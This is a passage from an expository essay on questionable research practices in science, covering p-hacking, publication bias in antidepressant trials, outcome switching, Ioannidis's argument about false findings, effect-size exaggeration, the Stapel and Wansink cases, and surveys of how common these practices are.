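The other common defence is that science needs exploration. A researcher might concede that different data would have led to a different paper, but argue that a paper should report what the researcher found. Gelman and Loken largely agree. They say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses in advance, and that their applied work is full of choices that depended on the data. But they object to keeping the p-value, because once the analysis depends on the data, a researcher can no longer claim that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

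Where new data are easy to collect, a researcher can explore one sample and then test the resulting hypothesis on another, with the analysis fixed. Gelman and Loken describe how Nosek, Spies and Motyl did this before publishing, after finding a large, significant relationship between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. Their second sample was big enough to give more than 99% power if the first estimate was right, and the result was p = 0.59. The case shows how little protection a promising first result gives, because the power calculation relied on an estimate that chance had probably inflated, though one case cannot show how often this happens. Economists and political scientists often can't run such a test, because they can't collect another set of wars or financial crises.

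### Selection among laboratories

Selection can also act on researchers themselves. If journals prefer significant results and universities hire people who publish a lot, habits that produce more such results, true or false, will spread as successful laboratories train more students. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a computer model of this process in which researchers never cheat or change methods to get ahead. Gelman (2016), in a blog post about the paper, also titled *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, welcomed the idea partly because he too saw incentives to follow forking paths towards significance.

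The model has 100 laboratories. Each repeatedly picks a hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true, and tests it. Novel positive results are always publishable and novel negative results never are. Two traits describe a laboratory's methods:

- Power, W, here covers the whole research process and not only the statistical test.
- Effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for rigour. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work.

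The false-positive rate is W / (1 + (1 − W)e), and the probability of starting a study in each time step is 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀(e). Laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. The formulas show what a laboratory gains by being less careful:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Positive results per 100 time steps | Share of them that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
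| 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

At each time step, the model draws ten laboratories at random and retires the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the laboratory with the best publication record founds a new one, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. When Smaldino and McElreath held power at 0.8 and let effort vary over a million steps, effort fell sharply and false discoveries came to dominate the literature.

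They then added replication, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing. Effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. Some careless laboratories avoided failed replications by luck, and because they published so much, they had the best records and were the ones that others copied.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the model from its written description and reproduced all but one of the main results. The exception came from a coding error in a simulation in which laboratories' replication rates could evolve. In the corrected version, replication temporarily rises to nearly 100% of studies, because quick, careless replications are the easiest papers to publish, then falls as careless new research brings greater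 rewards. The false-positive rate still climbs to 67%.

The model shows that poor methods can spread without bad intentions, but not that they did. Smaldino and McElreath's real-world evidence is a set of 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 24% and showed no sign of improvement despite decades of advice. That fits their account, but it would also fit if researchers simply misunderstood power, and they call the evidence insufficient to settle the matter.

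The result also depends on what effort achieves. In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) let laboratories use effort to find better hypotheses as well as to test them carefully. With minimal effort, 1% of a laboratory's hypotheses were true, and with enough effort the share approached 25%. Careful science could then persist, because laboratories that put in less effort picked worse hypotheses and got fewer positive results. Whether careful or careless science emerged depended on where the laboratories started. When every laboratory got the better hypotheses regardless of effort, careless science prevailed again.

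Funders might change the outcome faster than universities could reform hiring. In the extended model in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019), funders awarded grants by lottery among laboratories that met a standard of rigour. This reduced false discoveries, especially when journals also published more negative results and reviewers caught more errors. Without funding aimed at rigour, the changes at journals still made the published literature more reliable but were less likely to improve laboratories' methods.

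## Selective reporting: which results reach the reader

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, no laboratory could ever publish a new negative result. Real research passes through less absolute filters. Selective reporting means letting the result decide which analyses, outcomes or studies become public, and it happens at four levels. Take a researcher who planned to test whether a course improves memory and found no effect:

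- She can select the analysis, for example by reporting only the way of handling outliers that makes the effect on memory significant.
- She can switch outcomes, presenting reading scores as her main result and leaving out the memory scores.
- She can change the hypothesis, writing an introduction that predicts an effect on reading.
- She can put the whole study away, or a journal can reject it because nothing was significant. Either way the result is publication bias, in which the published studies differ systematically from all the studies that researchers ran.

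The levels of selective reporting overlap. Rerunning a failed experiment until it works is what Cai and colleagues call fast p-hacking, and each discarded attempt is also an unreported study.

### Hypotheses written after the results

In *HARKing* (1998), the social psychologist Norbert Kerr named the third of these practices, hypothesizing after the results are known, and defined it as presenting a hypothesis that the results suggested as if it had come before them. His survey data suggested that at least some forms were common and that researchers widely disapproved of them.

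Rubin (2017) distinguishes three concealed forms of HARKing in *When Does HARKing Hurt?* A researcher can build a hypothesis from her results, search the literature afterwards for one that fits them, or drop a hypothesis that failed. The course researcher might do all three in one introduction. Or she could openly write that she expected an effect on memory, found one on reading instead, and thinks someone should test the effect on reading in a new sample. Readers would then know that her data suggested the idea and so cannot serve as an independent test of it.

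In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin argues that the harms Kerr listed are unproven or come from other practices. He has a point about the statistics, because the scores are the same no matter when the researcher thought of her explanation, and the inflated error rate comes from choosing among tests. But concealing when she thought of it hides a failed prediction. A reader who knew that the theory behind the course had wrongly predicted better memory would trust that theory less.

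Readers can rarely tell when a researcher thought of a hypothesis unless she preregistered it. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026), a survey of sports science, examined 134 preregistered articles that stated a hypothesis. In 13 of them, the hypothesis differed from the preregistered one, and for another 80, the preregistration contained no hypothesis. Some of those 80 teams may have had one in mind without writing it down, so the survey can't show how many came up with theirs later.

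### What the drug regulator received

Publication bias is hard to measure because the evidence for it is in unpublished studies. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the file drawer problem in 1979. Sparks (2009), in *Prying Open the File Drawer*, recounts Rosenthal's worst case, in which the journals contain only the 5% of studies that are false positives and the other 95% stay in researchers' file drawers. Statistical tests on published results can't rule out severe bias. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows mathematically that some kinds of selection can badly distort a literature without being detectable from its test statistics.

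Drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in an application to sell a drug. They specify the outcomes and methods in advance, then submit the results and the raw data, so the FDA has results from these trials even if no journal publishes them. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what journals published about them.

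| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The questionable trials mostly missed significance on the main outcome but reached it on several others. A doctor who read the journals would have found 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) apparently positive. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) to be positive.

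Among the trials published as positive despite the verdict, 11 involved outcome switching. In each, the planned main outcome was not significant, and the article highlighted a different result. Nine articles omitted the planned result, and two gave it less prominence than a favourable one.

The journals also made the drugs look stronger. The average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's data, an inflation of about a third. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%. The FDA's figures for the published trials alone give an average of 0.37, so the unpublished trials account for a little over half of the inflation, and changes inside the published articles account for the rest.

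Even in the FDA's data, the drugs beat placebo on average. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the negative trials or journals had rejected them. Sample size doesn't explain the difference between the published and unpublished trials, because the typical trial in each group was about the same size.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in a follow-up with the same main title, examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals published all 15 positive trials as positive. They accurately reported 7 of the other 15, compared with 3 of 36 in the original study (4 of 37 by the follow-up's slightly different count). Six trials were never published. Five of those tested vilazodone, for which only the two positive trials were published.

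The remaining two, both of desvenlafaxine, show how the levels combine. A single article pooled them, handled dropouts by a method other than the planned one, and reported a significant benefit. When Turner and colleagues pooled the results of the planned analyses instead, the p-value was 0.27.

Overall, the journals inflated the effect of the newer drugs by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older ones. There was no sign of bias for the two newest drugs. The improvement followed new rules on trial registration, but also lawsuits and bad publicity, and four drugs are too few to separate these causes.

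Publishing a negative result doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice it. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, followed 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74. About half were negative or questionable, and 25 of these were published in journals. Ten of the 25 were reported as positive. Many of the remaining 15 articles presented the result favourably, and one reported a p-value of 0.10 but still concluded that fluoxetine's effect was "significantly more marked" than that of placebo. Only four articles stated clearly that the drug had done no better than placebo. Other researchers cited the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones.

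Selective reporting also happens without commercial motives. Driessen, Hollon and colleagues (2015), in *Does Publication Bias Inflate the Apparent Efficacy of Psychological Treatment*, traced 55 trials of psychotherapy for depression funded by the US National Institutes of Health and found that 13 had never been published. Adding the missing data that they could obtain reduced the estimated effect size from 0.52 to 0.39, though with wide margins of error.

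Other fields may be less affected. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) cites Mathur and VanderWeele, who examined many meta-analyses in medicine and psychology and found that publication bias was generally mild, except in developmental psychology. But such estimates are limited because they rely on published results. The same paper describes a comparison in which meta-analyses gave effects nearly three times as large, on average, as replications of the same findings.

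### Switched outcomes in five medical journals

The antidepressant studies examined old trials, while the COMPare project at the University of Oxford checked new ones as they were published and asked the journals for corrections. For *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues assessed all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with the protocol written before the trial or, if that was not public, with the trial's registry entry.

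All five journals were on the list of those endorsing CONSORT, a guideline on reporting trials. CONSORT lets researchers change their outcomes after a trial begins, as long as the article declares and explains the change. COMPare therefore counted every declared change as correct. (Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study at the end, and declared both.)

The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes, the ones on which a trial's success depends, and 55% of the secondary ones. They also contained 365 new outcomes not declared as new, more than five per trial. The team found discrepancies in 58 trials and wrote to the journal about each one.

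| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter. The *BMJ* published its letters only as online comments, but it issued a formal correction to one trial, the only one of the 58 to have its outcomes corrected.

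Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT. They and the editors of *JAMA* said that they lacked the space to report every outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the many undeclared outcomes that the papers added. The *New England Journal* editors also suggested that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a task that took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

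The *Annals* editors gave a more substantial defence, writing that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a good reason to allow changes, but CONSORT already allows them, and the complaint was that the articles had not declared them. The editors also considered registries less reliable than protocols, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began.

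COMPare's figures don't show how much the switching misled anyone. A missing secondary outcome may be trivial or may appear in a later article, and the letters made no claims about motive. The evidence that switching favours significant results comes from a 2015 review that Goldacre and colleagues cite. Eight of the studies it covered checked for this and found it in half the trials. Goldacre and colleagues were also parties to the dispute they described, but they published all their coding, and critics with a strong incentive to find mistakes found two among 756 discrepancies.

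### How many positive findings are false

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated how questionable research practices affect the share of findings that are true. Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 50% power and a 5% false-positive rate, its studies detect 50 of the true hypotheses and produce false positives for 45 of the 900 false ones. Even without questionable practices, then, 45 of the 95 positive results (47%) are false.

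Now suppose that flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate to 30%, about what Simmons and colleagues got by combining three common flexible practices. If power stays the same, there are 270 false positives and 50 true ones, so 84% of the 320 positive results are false. If journals also publish only positive results, those 320 make up the whole literature, and the 630 studies that correctly found no effect are left out.

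In general, if R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses, W is power and α is the error rate, the share of positive results that are true is WR / (WR + α). Ioannidis added a bias term, u, for the proportion of otherwise negative results that researchers report as positive. Bias raises α to α + u(1 − α). It also raises W to W + u(1 − W), because some of those negative results come from tests of true hypotheses. In the example, a u of 0.26 raises the error rate to 30% and power to 63%, so 81% of positive results are false, slightly fewer than if power stayed fixed.

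Ioannidis applied his formula to several kinds of research. For a large, well-run trial of a treatment with an even chance of working, he calculated that 85% of positive findings would be true. For an exploratory study of disease risks, with one true hypothesis for every ten false ones and a bias (u) of 0.3, the figure was 20%. The claim in his title, that most published research findings are false, follows if most research is more like the second example.

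The main objection to Ioannidis's argument is that he assumed his conclusion. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a response subtitled *Problems in the Analysis*, pointed out that the only study designs whose findings came out more likely true than false were those he had given at least an even chance of being right at the start. They blamed two assumptions, one of which was the size of the bias term, u. With ten false hypotheses for each true one and a u of just 0.1, positive findings would be only 50% likely to be true, even in a study with perfect power and no chance errors.

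The other criticism was that Ioannidis treated all significant results alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.04. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, if researchers did not use flexible analysis, about 9% of the results with p-values below 0.001 would be false, compared with 47% of all significant results.

Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any threshold, that most research outside large randomized trials would probably fall below 50% even without bias, and that many studies had documented bias. But documenting bias does not establish the value of u, which nobody knows for science as a whole. His formula is sound, but the claim in his title rests on assumed inputs, not a count of false findings.

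Ioannidis also argued that findings become less reliable as more teams chase the same question. Goodman and Greenland answered that more teams produce more false positives but don't raise the proportion of positive results that are false. They are right if every result is counted, since 47% of all positive results are still false when ten teams test each of the 1,000 hypotheses honestly. But Ioannidis is right about the hypotheses that readers hear about if each one makes the news as soon as one team gets a positive result. In that case, 361 of the 461 hypotheses in the news will be false, or 78%.

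Another criticism is that effects don't divide into true and false, since many are real but small. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated fields with a continuous range of effects and counted a finding as true if the effect exceeded a minimum size. In the more realistic versions, the share of findings that counted as true fell from 85% to between 76% and 80% for the large trial, and it stayed below 20% for the exploratory studies. The argument holds up against this criticism, but it still depends on the assumptions about bias and about how many hypotheses are true.

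### Why significant effects look too large

Selection also distorts findings that are true. Suppose a course raises test scores by 2 points, and a small study estimates this effect with a standard error of 2 points. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 3.92 points in this case. A study like this can get a significant result in the right direction only if its estimate is almost double the true effect or larger.

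About 17% of such studies will reach significance. Measured in standard errors, the estimates from all the studies follow a normal curve centred on 1, and the average of those above 1.96 is 1 + φ(0.96) / (1 − Φ(0.96)), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. This equals 1 + 0.252 / 0.169, or about 2.5. The average significant study therefore reports a gain of about 5 points instead of the true 2, although the average of all the studies, significant or not, is correct.

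In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) called this factor the exaggeration ratio and urged researchers to estimate it when they design a study. They also recommended estimating the chance that a significant result points in the wrong direction. For the course, that chance is under 1%, but it would be more than 15% if the true effect were about a third of a standard error.

van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that exaggeration always increases as power falls. It also increases with a stricter threshold. Requiring a p-value below 0.005 would prevent most false positives, but the significant studies of the course would then overstate its effect 3.2 times instead of 2.5. Confidence intervals suffer as well. Among the studies significant at the usual level, the 95% interval would contain the true effect only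 84% of the time.

The example is close to typical for medicine. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), van Zwet, Schwab and Senn estimated the true power of 23,747 randomized trials from a large database of medical reviews.

| Position among the trials | True effect, in standard errors | Power | Average exaggeration if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.37 | 7% | 6.3 times |
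| Median | 0.84 | 13% | 2.9 times |
| 75th percentile | 1.72 | 41% | 1.6 times |
| 90th percentile | 3.01 | 85% | 1.1 times |

Even well-planned trials can have low power, because most aim for at least 80% power to detect a benefit that would matter to patients, and many treatments turn out to do less than that. An estimate right at the significance threshold is typically exaggerated by a factor of about 1.7. Dividing it by 2.9 would overcorrect, because trials of stronger treatments supply a disproportionate share of the significant results. Van Zwet and colleagues propose shrinking each estimate towards zero by an amount based on the whole collection of trials, which roughly removes the exaggeration. Some statisticians will object to treating a new trial as another draw from thousands of unrelated ones.

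The filter's effect is visible in the medical literature. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from the Medline database, each expressed as an estimate divided by its standard error, and found a striking shortage between −2 and 2, where results are not significant. They also collected 732 results from preliminary analyses, which researchers had run before deciding which variables to keep. Small values were the most common among these, and there was no shortage. Journals and researchers both contribute to the shortage in Medline, but effects can be exaggerated even when neither does anything wrong. A reader who has every result but pays attention only to the significant ones will also overestimate effects.

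## Whether questionable practices are closer to error or to fraud

Suppose four researchers each test the memory course on ten unrelated outcomes and report only one that is significant. If the course is useless, each of them has about a 40% chance of a false positive, and a reader could not tell their papers apart. They differ only in what they know:

- Alice learned as a student to look through her outcomes for the one that "worked". She has no idea that this misleads anyone.
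- Beth suspects that it does, but has never looked into it.
- Carol knows exactly what it does to the false-positive rate. She reports the one result anyway because she is sure the course works.
- Diane knows too, and when a reviewer asks how many outcomes she measured, she answers "one".

Some researchers regard questionable practices as mild fraud, and some as a kind of error. Others treat them as a separate category and judge them by how much they mislead, whatever the researcher intended.

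### The case for mild fraud

The argument for calling questionable practices fraud rests on disclosure. A p-value implies that the researcher chose the test in advance, so someone who reports one test out of ten leaves readers believing something false and gets a publication out of it. One sentence would correct this, so lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting it. *Some statistical dirty laundry* (2015), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, Error Statistics, quotes a newsletter in which Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn urged researchers to include such statements: "If you did not drop any variables, say it."

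Some questionable practices involve writing something untrue, not just leaving something out. For example, a researcher might report a p-value of 0.054 as below 0.05, or say that she predicted a result that surprised her.

All this describes Diane well. It also describes Carol. She is confident in the course, just as people who invent data may be confident in their theories, but that is no defence, because readers want to weigh the evidence for themselves and she has withheld most of it.

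The argument doesn't apply to Alice, who can't disclose a problem she has never heard of. Beth is a borderline case, because a vague worry about her method probably isn't recklessness as US rules define it.

### The case for error

People who see these practices as error point out that most researchers who use them learned them from supervisors and colleagues and consider them normal. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the investigation into the fraud of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data for years. The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, one for each of the three universities where he had worked, published a joint final report in November 2012. Willem Levelt wrote afterwards that they had examined all 137 of Stapel's publications. They found that 55 were fraudulent and that there was serious evidence of fraud in another 10. Ten doctoral dissertations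 completed under Stapel were at least partly fraudulent.

The committees also came across many bad practices that did not involve invented data, which became known as "sloppy science". Error Statistics quotes their list. Researchers reran a failed experiment with small changes until it worked, then reported only the successful version. If an experimental group did not differ from its control group, they compared it with a control group from a different experiment. They left out a condition that spoiled the pattern, or removed outliers when a result was not significant. The committees called the use of such methods to suppress negative results "verification bias".

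Some of the people they interviewed defended these practices, saying that they had learned them on the job and that "everyone in my research environment does the same", as did the people they talked to at international conferences. Alice would say much the same. These habits may also have helped Stapel, because colleagues who are used to reporting only successes have less reason to suspect someone whose experiments always succeed. The University of Groningen's *Stapel fraud case a catalyst for integrity discussion* (2012) reports the committees' conclusion that science around Stapel had "failed" on a major scale, and that this contributed significantly to the late discovery of the fraud.

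It is uncertain how far this applies beyond Stapel's circle. Cossins's news report on the findings, *Social Psychology Damned Again*, quotes the committees' verdict of "general neglect" of scientific standards "from the bottom to the top". *The Levelt critique of social psychology is "sloppy science"*, an opinion piece in Tilburg University's newspaper, Univers, accused the committees of slandering the discipline with the benefit of hindsight. Journal reviewers had been reading the work of a star with a spotless reputation, whereas the committees already knew that most of it was fraudulent. But the committees had written that they were not suggesting unsound practices were commonplace in social psychology, although they thought the field should investigate itself. Their interviewees also had an obvious motive for describing their own conduct as normal.

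Even where a practice is normal, the people who use it may know that it misleads. Researchers defended the borrowed control group, for example, by arguing that all the groups were random samples and therefore equivalent. Someone could make this statistical mistake sincerely, but it doesn't explain why the researchers never mentioned the swap in their articles. Scientific American's *The continuum between outright fraud and sloppy science* suggests that some of the psychologists may not have understood statistics or what a rigorous test requires. The committees also found statistical incompetence, but listed it separately from verification bias.

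"Error" is therefore a fair description of Alice and perhaps of Beth. It doesn't fit Carol, who has made no mistake about the method.

### The Wansink case

Brian Wansink ran a laboratory at Cornell University that studied eating habits. In a November 2016 blog post offering career advice, he praised a visiting doctoral student to whom he had given the data from a study of an all-you-can-eat Italian buffet, where some customers had paid half as much as others. The original hypothesis had failed, so he suggested other directions. Day after day, the two of them thought of new hypotheses and reanalysed the data, and they published several papers from it.

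Someone who thought this was wrong would probably not have published it, so at that point Wansink looks like Alice. Readers of the post quickly called it p-hacking. He replied that people should not confuse p-hacking with "deep data dives", but he had now been told of the problem. In 2018, BuzzFeed News published emails in which he had advised the student, before she arrived, to look separately at men, women, lunch customers, dinner customers, people sitting alone and many other groups. The emails don't show whether he thought there was anything wrong with such a wide search.

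Meanwhile, three outside researchers, Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nick Brown, had reported about 150 inconsistencies in the numbers in four of the papers. In September 2018, Cornell announced that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreported data, problematic statistical techniques, failure to document and preserve results, and inappropriate authorship. He resigned, but said there had been no fraud and no intentional misreporting. Both statements can be true, since misconduct can be reckless as well as intentional. Because Cornell's finding covered more than statistics, the case doesn't settle whether p-hacking alone would have counted as misconduct.

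### The case for judging by effect

An editor deciding whether to correct a paper needs to know that the researcher tested ten outcomes, but not why she reported only one. All four papers on the memory course need the same correction, because the error rate depends on the procedure, not the motive. The definition by Nagy and colleagues suits this purpose because it leaves out intention. Replication Index (2016), discussing one of Stapel's retracted articles, says that questionable practices are not considered fraud "although the end result is the same", namely that the published results are no longer credible evidence. According to the post, Stapel used both questionable practices and fraud.

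Practices between error and fraud can't be identified by their effects alone, since a typing slip or data from invented pupils can mislead readers as badly as an unreported outcome. The practices people call questionable also have very different effects. Testing ten outcomes produces many more false positives, while adding an undeserving author to a paper doesn't change the results.

Researchers have rarely measured these effects. Nazarovets (2026), in *Scientific misconduct, questionable research practices, and research climate*, reviewed 229 survey and interview studies and found that researchers seldom defined harm explicitly and mostly inferred it from how common and how serious respondents thought a practice was. Simulations like those of Stefan and Schönbrodt can estimate the effects of statistical practices, but not those of poor supervision or biased reviewing.

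The effect of a practice also isn't enough to decide how to treat the researcher. Alice needs a statistics course, but it wouldn't help Carol, who already knows the material well. Nazarovets cites a study of research integrity officers, who handle allegations, which found that many researchers in misconduct cases had already completed ethics training.

If journals required every paper to state how many outcomes the researchers had measured, that rule would separate the four researchers better than any of the labels. Alice would readily write "ten", and Beth probably would too. Carol would have to choose between publishing the nine results she considers unimportant and stating a falsehood. Diane would write "one", which would give an investigator a false statement to check.

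### How many researchers use these practices

If most researchers use a practice, it is harder to argue that using it breaks with the profession's standards. The best-known survey of these practices is by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), who emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities and got 2,155 responses. They asked whether respondents had ever engaged in each of ten practices, including falsifying data. They also told some respondents that they would donate to a charity on the respondents' behalf, and would give more if an algorithm scored their answers as more truthful.

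In the group with this incentive, 67% admitted that they had at some point failed to report all of a study's outcomes, and 58% that they had decided whether to collect more data after checking for significance. Half had reported only the studies that "worked", and 35% had presented an unexpected finding as one they had predicted. Only 1.7% admitted to falsifying data. Of those who completed the survey, 94% admitted to at least one of the ten practices. *Questionable research practices among Italian research psychologists* (Agnoli, Wicherts and colleagues, 2017) repeated the survey in Italy and found that 88% did.

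John and colleagues concluded that some of these practices might be the norm. In *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, Fiedler and Schwarz (2015) objected that the survey didn't support this, partly because some of its questions were ambiguous. A careful researcher who runs dozens of extra checks can't publish them all, so she may truthfully say she has failed to report all her outcomes, even though she has misled nobody. More importantly, the share of researchers who have ever used a practice doesn't show how often they use it.

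Fiedler and Schwarz surveyed 1,138 members of the German Psychological Society to measure how often researchers use questionable practices. They reworded seven of the ten questions to exclude innocent cases, for instance by asking only about outcomes "relevant for a finding". Anyone who admitted a practice then estimated the percentage of their published findings it had affected. About 47% of respondents had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, but the practice affected only 10% of findings when averaged over all respondents. For rounding down p-values, the figures were 22% and 3.9%. Across all ten practices, the share of respondents who had ever used a practice was about five times the share of findings it affected.

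Estimating how much of the literature is unreliable requires the prevalence, and one finding in ten with a false claim of prediction is still a lot. The dispute over error and fraud is partly about whether people who use a practice are behaving abnormally by their colleagues' standards, and for that the share of people who have ever used it is also relevant. Neither figure is precise, since few people can remember what percentage of their findings they obtained in a particular way.

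Later surveys covered all fields of research. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, invited researchers throughout the Netherlands to take part. Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024), in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, surveyed researchers in Denmark, Austria, Croatia, Britain and the United States in 2018. Entradas, Feng and Sousa (2026), in *The 'shades of grey' in research integrity*, surveyed researchers in Portugal.

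| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Practices per respondent | Period | Admitted at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 6,813 | 21% at participating institutions | 11 | Last three years | 51%, frequently |
| Five countries | 4,709 | 22% in Denmark, 4% elsewhere | 9, from a list of 25 | Recent publications | About 90% |
| Portugal | 1,573 | 17% | 12 | Not specified | 91% |

The Dutch figure is lower mainly because it counts only people who placed themselves at 5 or above on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). It isn't a measure of p-hacking, since the practices it covers include poor supervision (15%) and inadequate note-taking (14.5%). The most common practice was failing to submit valid negative studies for publication (17.5%).

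Schneider and colleagues included more of the statistical practices. Among the Danish respondents to whom the questions applied, 47% had recently presented a hypothesis as if it had come before the results, and 38% had p-hacked. The most common practice was excessive self-citation, at 64%. Following Fiedler and Schwarz, they also calculated prevalence, which was on average about a third of the share who admitted use. Their method was rough because respondents marked a scale from 0 ("in no recent publications") to 6 ("in all recent publications"), and they counted a mark of 2 as a third of the person's publications, whether or not the person meant that.

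With response rates this low, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't, and nobody knows in which direction. The choice of questions affects the results even more. *How do PhD candidates perceive good research practices* cites three meta-analyses in which only 10% to 13% of researchers admitted to questionable practices and 2% to 3% admitted to misconduct.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues got higher figures for misconduct. They estimated that 4.3% of respondents had fabricated data and 4.2% had falsified something in the previous three years. For these two questions, they used a randomized response method, which uses chance to hide whether each person's answer is true. In one version, respondents privately roll a die. They answer "yes" if it shows one, "no" if it shows six, and truthfully otherwise. If 4.3% have fabricated data, about 19.5% will say yes. The researchers can work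 back from that total without knowing whether any particular "yes" is a confession. The weakness of the method is that small mistakes can noticeably change the estimate. In this version, if misunderstandings raise the share of "yes" answers by one percentage point, the estimate goes up by 1.5 points, which is a lot when the true figure is around 4%.

### What the answers reveal about intent

Some of the survey results bear on what respondents knew when they used a practice, though none of the surveys set out to establish this. In the survey by John and colleagues, the incentive to be truthful raised admissions of presenting an unexpected finding as a prediction from 27% to 35%, and admissions of stopping data collection early, after getting the desired result, from 16% to 23%. It made little difference to admissions of leaving out outcomes, which respondents considered more defensible. This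 suggests that some people had been hiding practices they thought would look bad, which Alice would have had no reason to do. But these people may have learned to see the practice as wrong only after using it.

Many researchers seem to have had doubts like Beth's. About 35% of the psychologists said they had doubted the integrity of their own research at least once, as did 45% of the ecologists and evolutionary biologists surveyed in *Questionable research practices in ecology and evolution* (Fraser, Parker and colleagues, 2018).

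The strongest support for the error position is that people who use a practice tend to approve of it. Fraser and colleagues asked 807 researchers how often they used each of ten practices and how often they thought people should use it. The two answers were strongly related, with a rank correlation of 0.6. Entradas and colleagues found that a person's view of how serious the practices were was a better predictor of how many they admitted to than age, seniority, field or number of publications. Adding this view to the statistical model raised the share of variation explained from 3% to 15%.

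Researchers may use a practice because they think it harmless, or decide that it is harmless because they have used it. Entradas and colleagues asked about both in the same questionnaire, so some respondents may also have adjusted one answer to match the other. Even the practice rated least serious averaged 2.8 on a scale where 3 means "serious" and 4 means "very serious", so the paper's title overstates the finding when it says that researchers admit to practices "that they do not perceive to be serious".

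John and colleagues found a similar gap. On a scale from 0 (indefensible) to 2 (defensible), people who admitted a practice rated their own use of it 1.70 on average. In a follow-up survey, where respondents rated all the practices whether or not they had used them, the averages in different branches of psychology were between 0.52 and 0.73. People seem to excuse in themselves what they condemn in others, but some of the gap would exist even without self-deception, because people who think a practice is defensible are more likely to have used it.

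On average, Schneider and colleagues' respondents thought a practice was 3.9 times as common in their field's recent publications as in their own. The ratio was only two or three for the most common practices, but nine or ten for stealing other researchers' unpublished ideas. Schneider and colleagues take a large gap as a sign that people see a practice as unacceptable and are reluctant to admit it. That is plausible, but guesses about other people are poor evidence. Fiedler and Schwarz asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands what percentage of all hypothesis tests involved each practice. The students' answers nearly matched the percentages of researchers in the US survey who had ever used it, although the true percentage of tests should be far lower. They seem to have been guessing from a general impression.

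Some survey questions specify intent. Brooker and Allum (2024), in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, analysed answers from 39,699 researchers, mostly in Europe. One question was about "wilfully" failing to cite work that contradicted the respondent's views, and another was about "deliberately" using someone else's unpublished idea without credit. Admitting to either means admitting intent, and researchers who did the same thing without realising have to answer "never", so the survey can't compare deliberate and accidental use. Very little of the variation in behaviour was between institutions or countries, so a few bad universities are unlikely to be responsible for the problem.

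Ignorance is even harder to detect this way, because people can't report a practice they don't recognise in themselves. In the Danish survey, 53% said they had recently reported a non-significant result as evidence of no effect, which is a well-known fallacy. Others may have done so without noticing.

To tell the four researchers apart, a survey would need questions on what respondents knew about a practice when they used it and what they told their co-authors and reviewers. Alice and Beth could answer truthfully with little risk to themselves, but Carol and Diane would have good reason to give the same answers as Alice.

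## What large replication projects found

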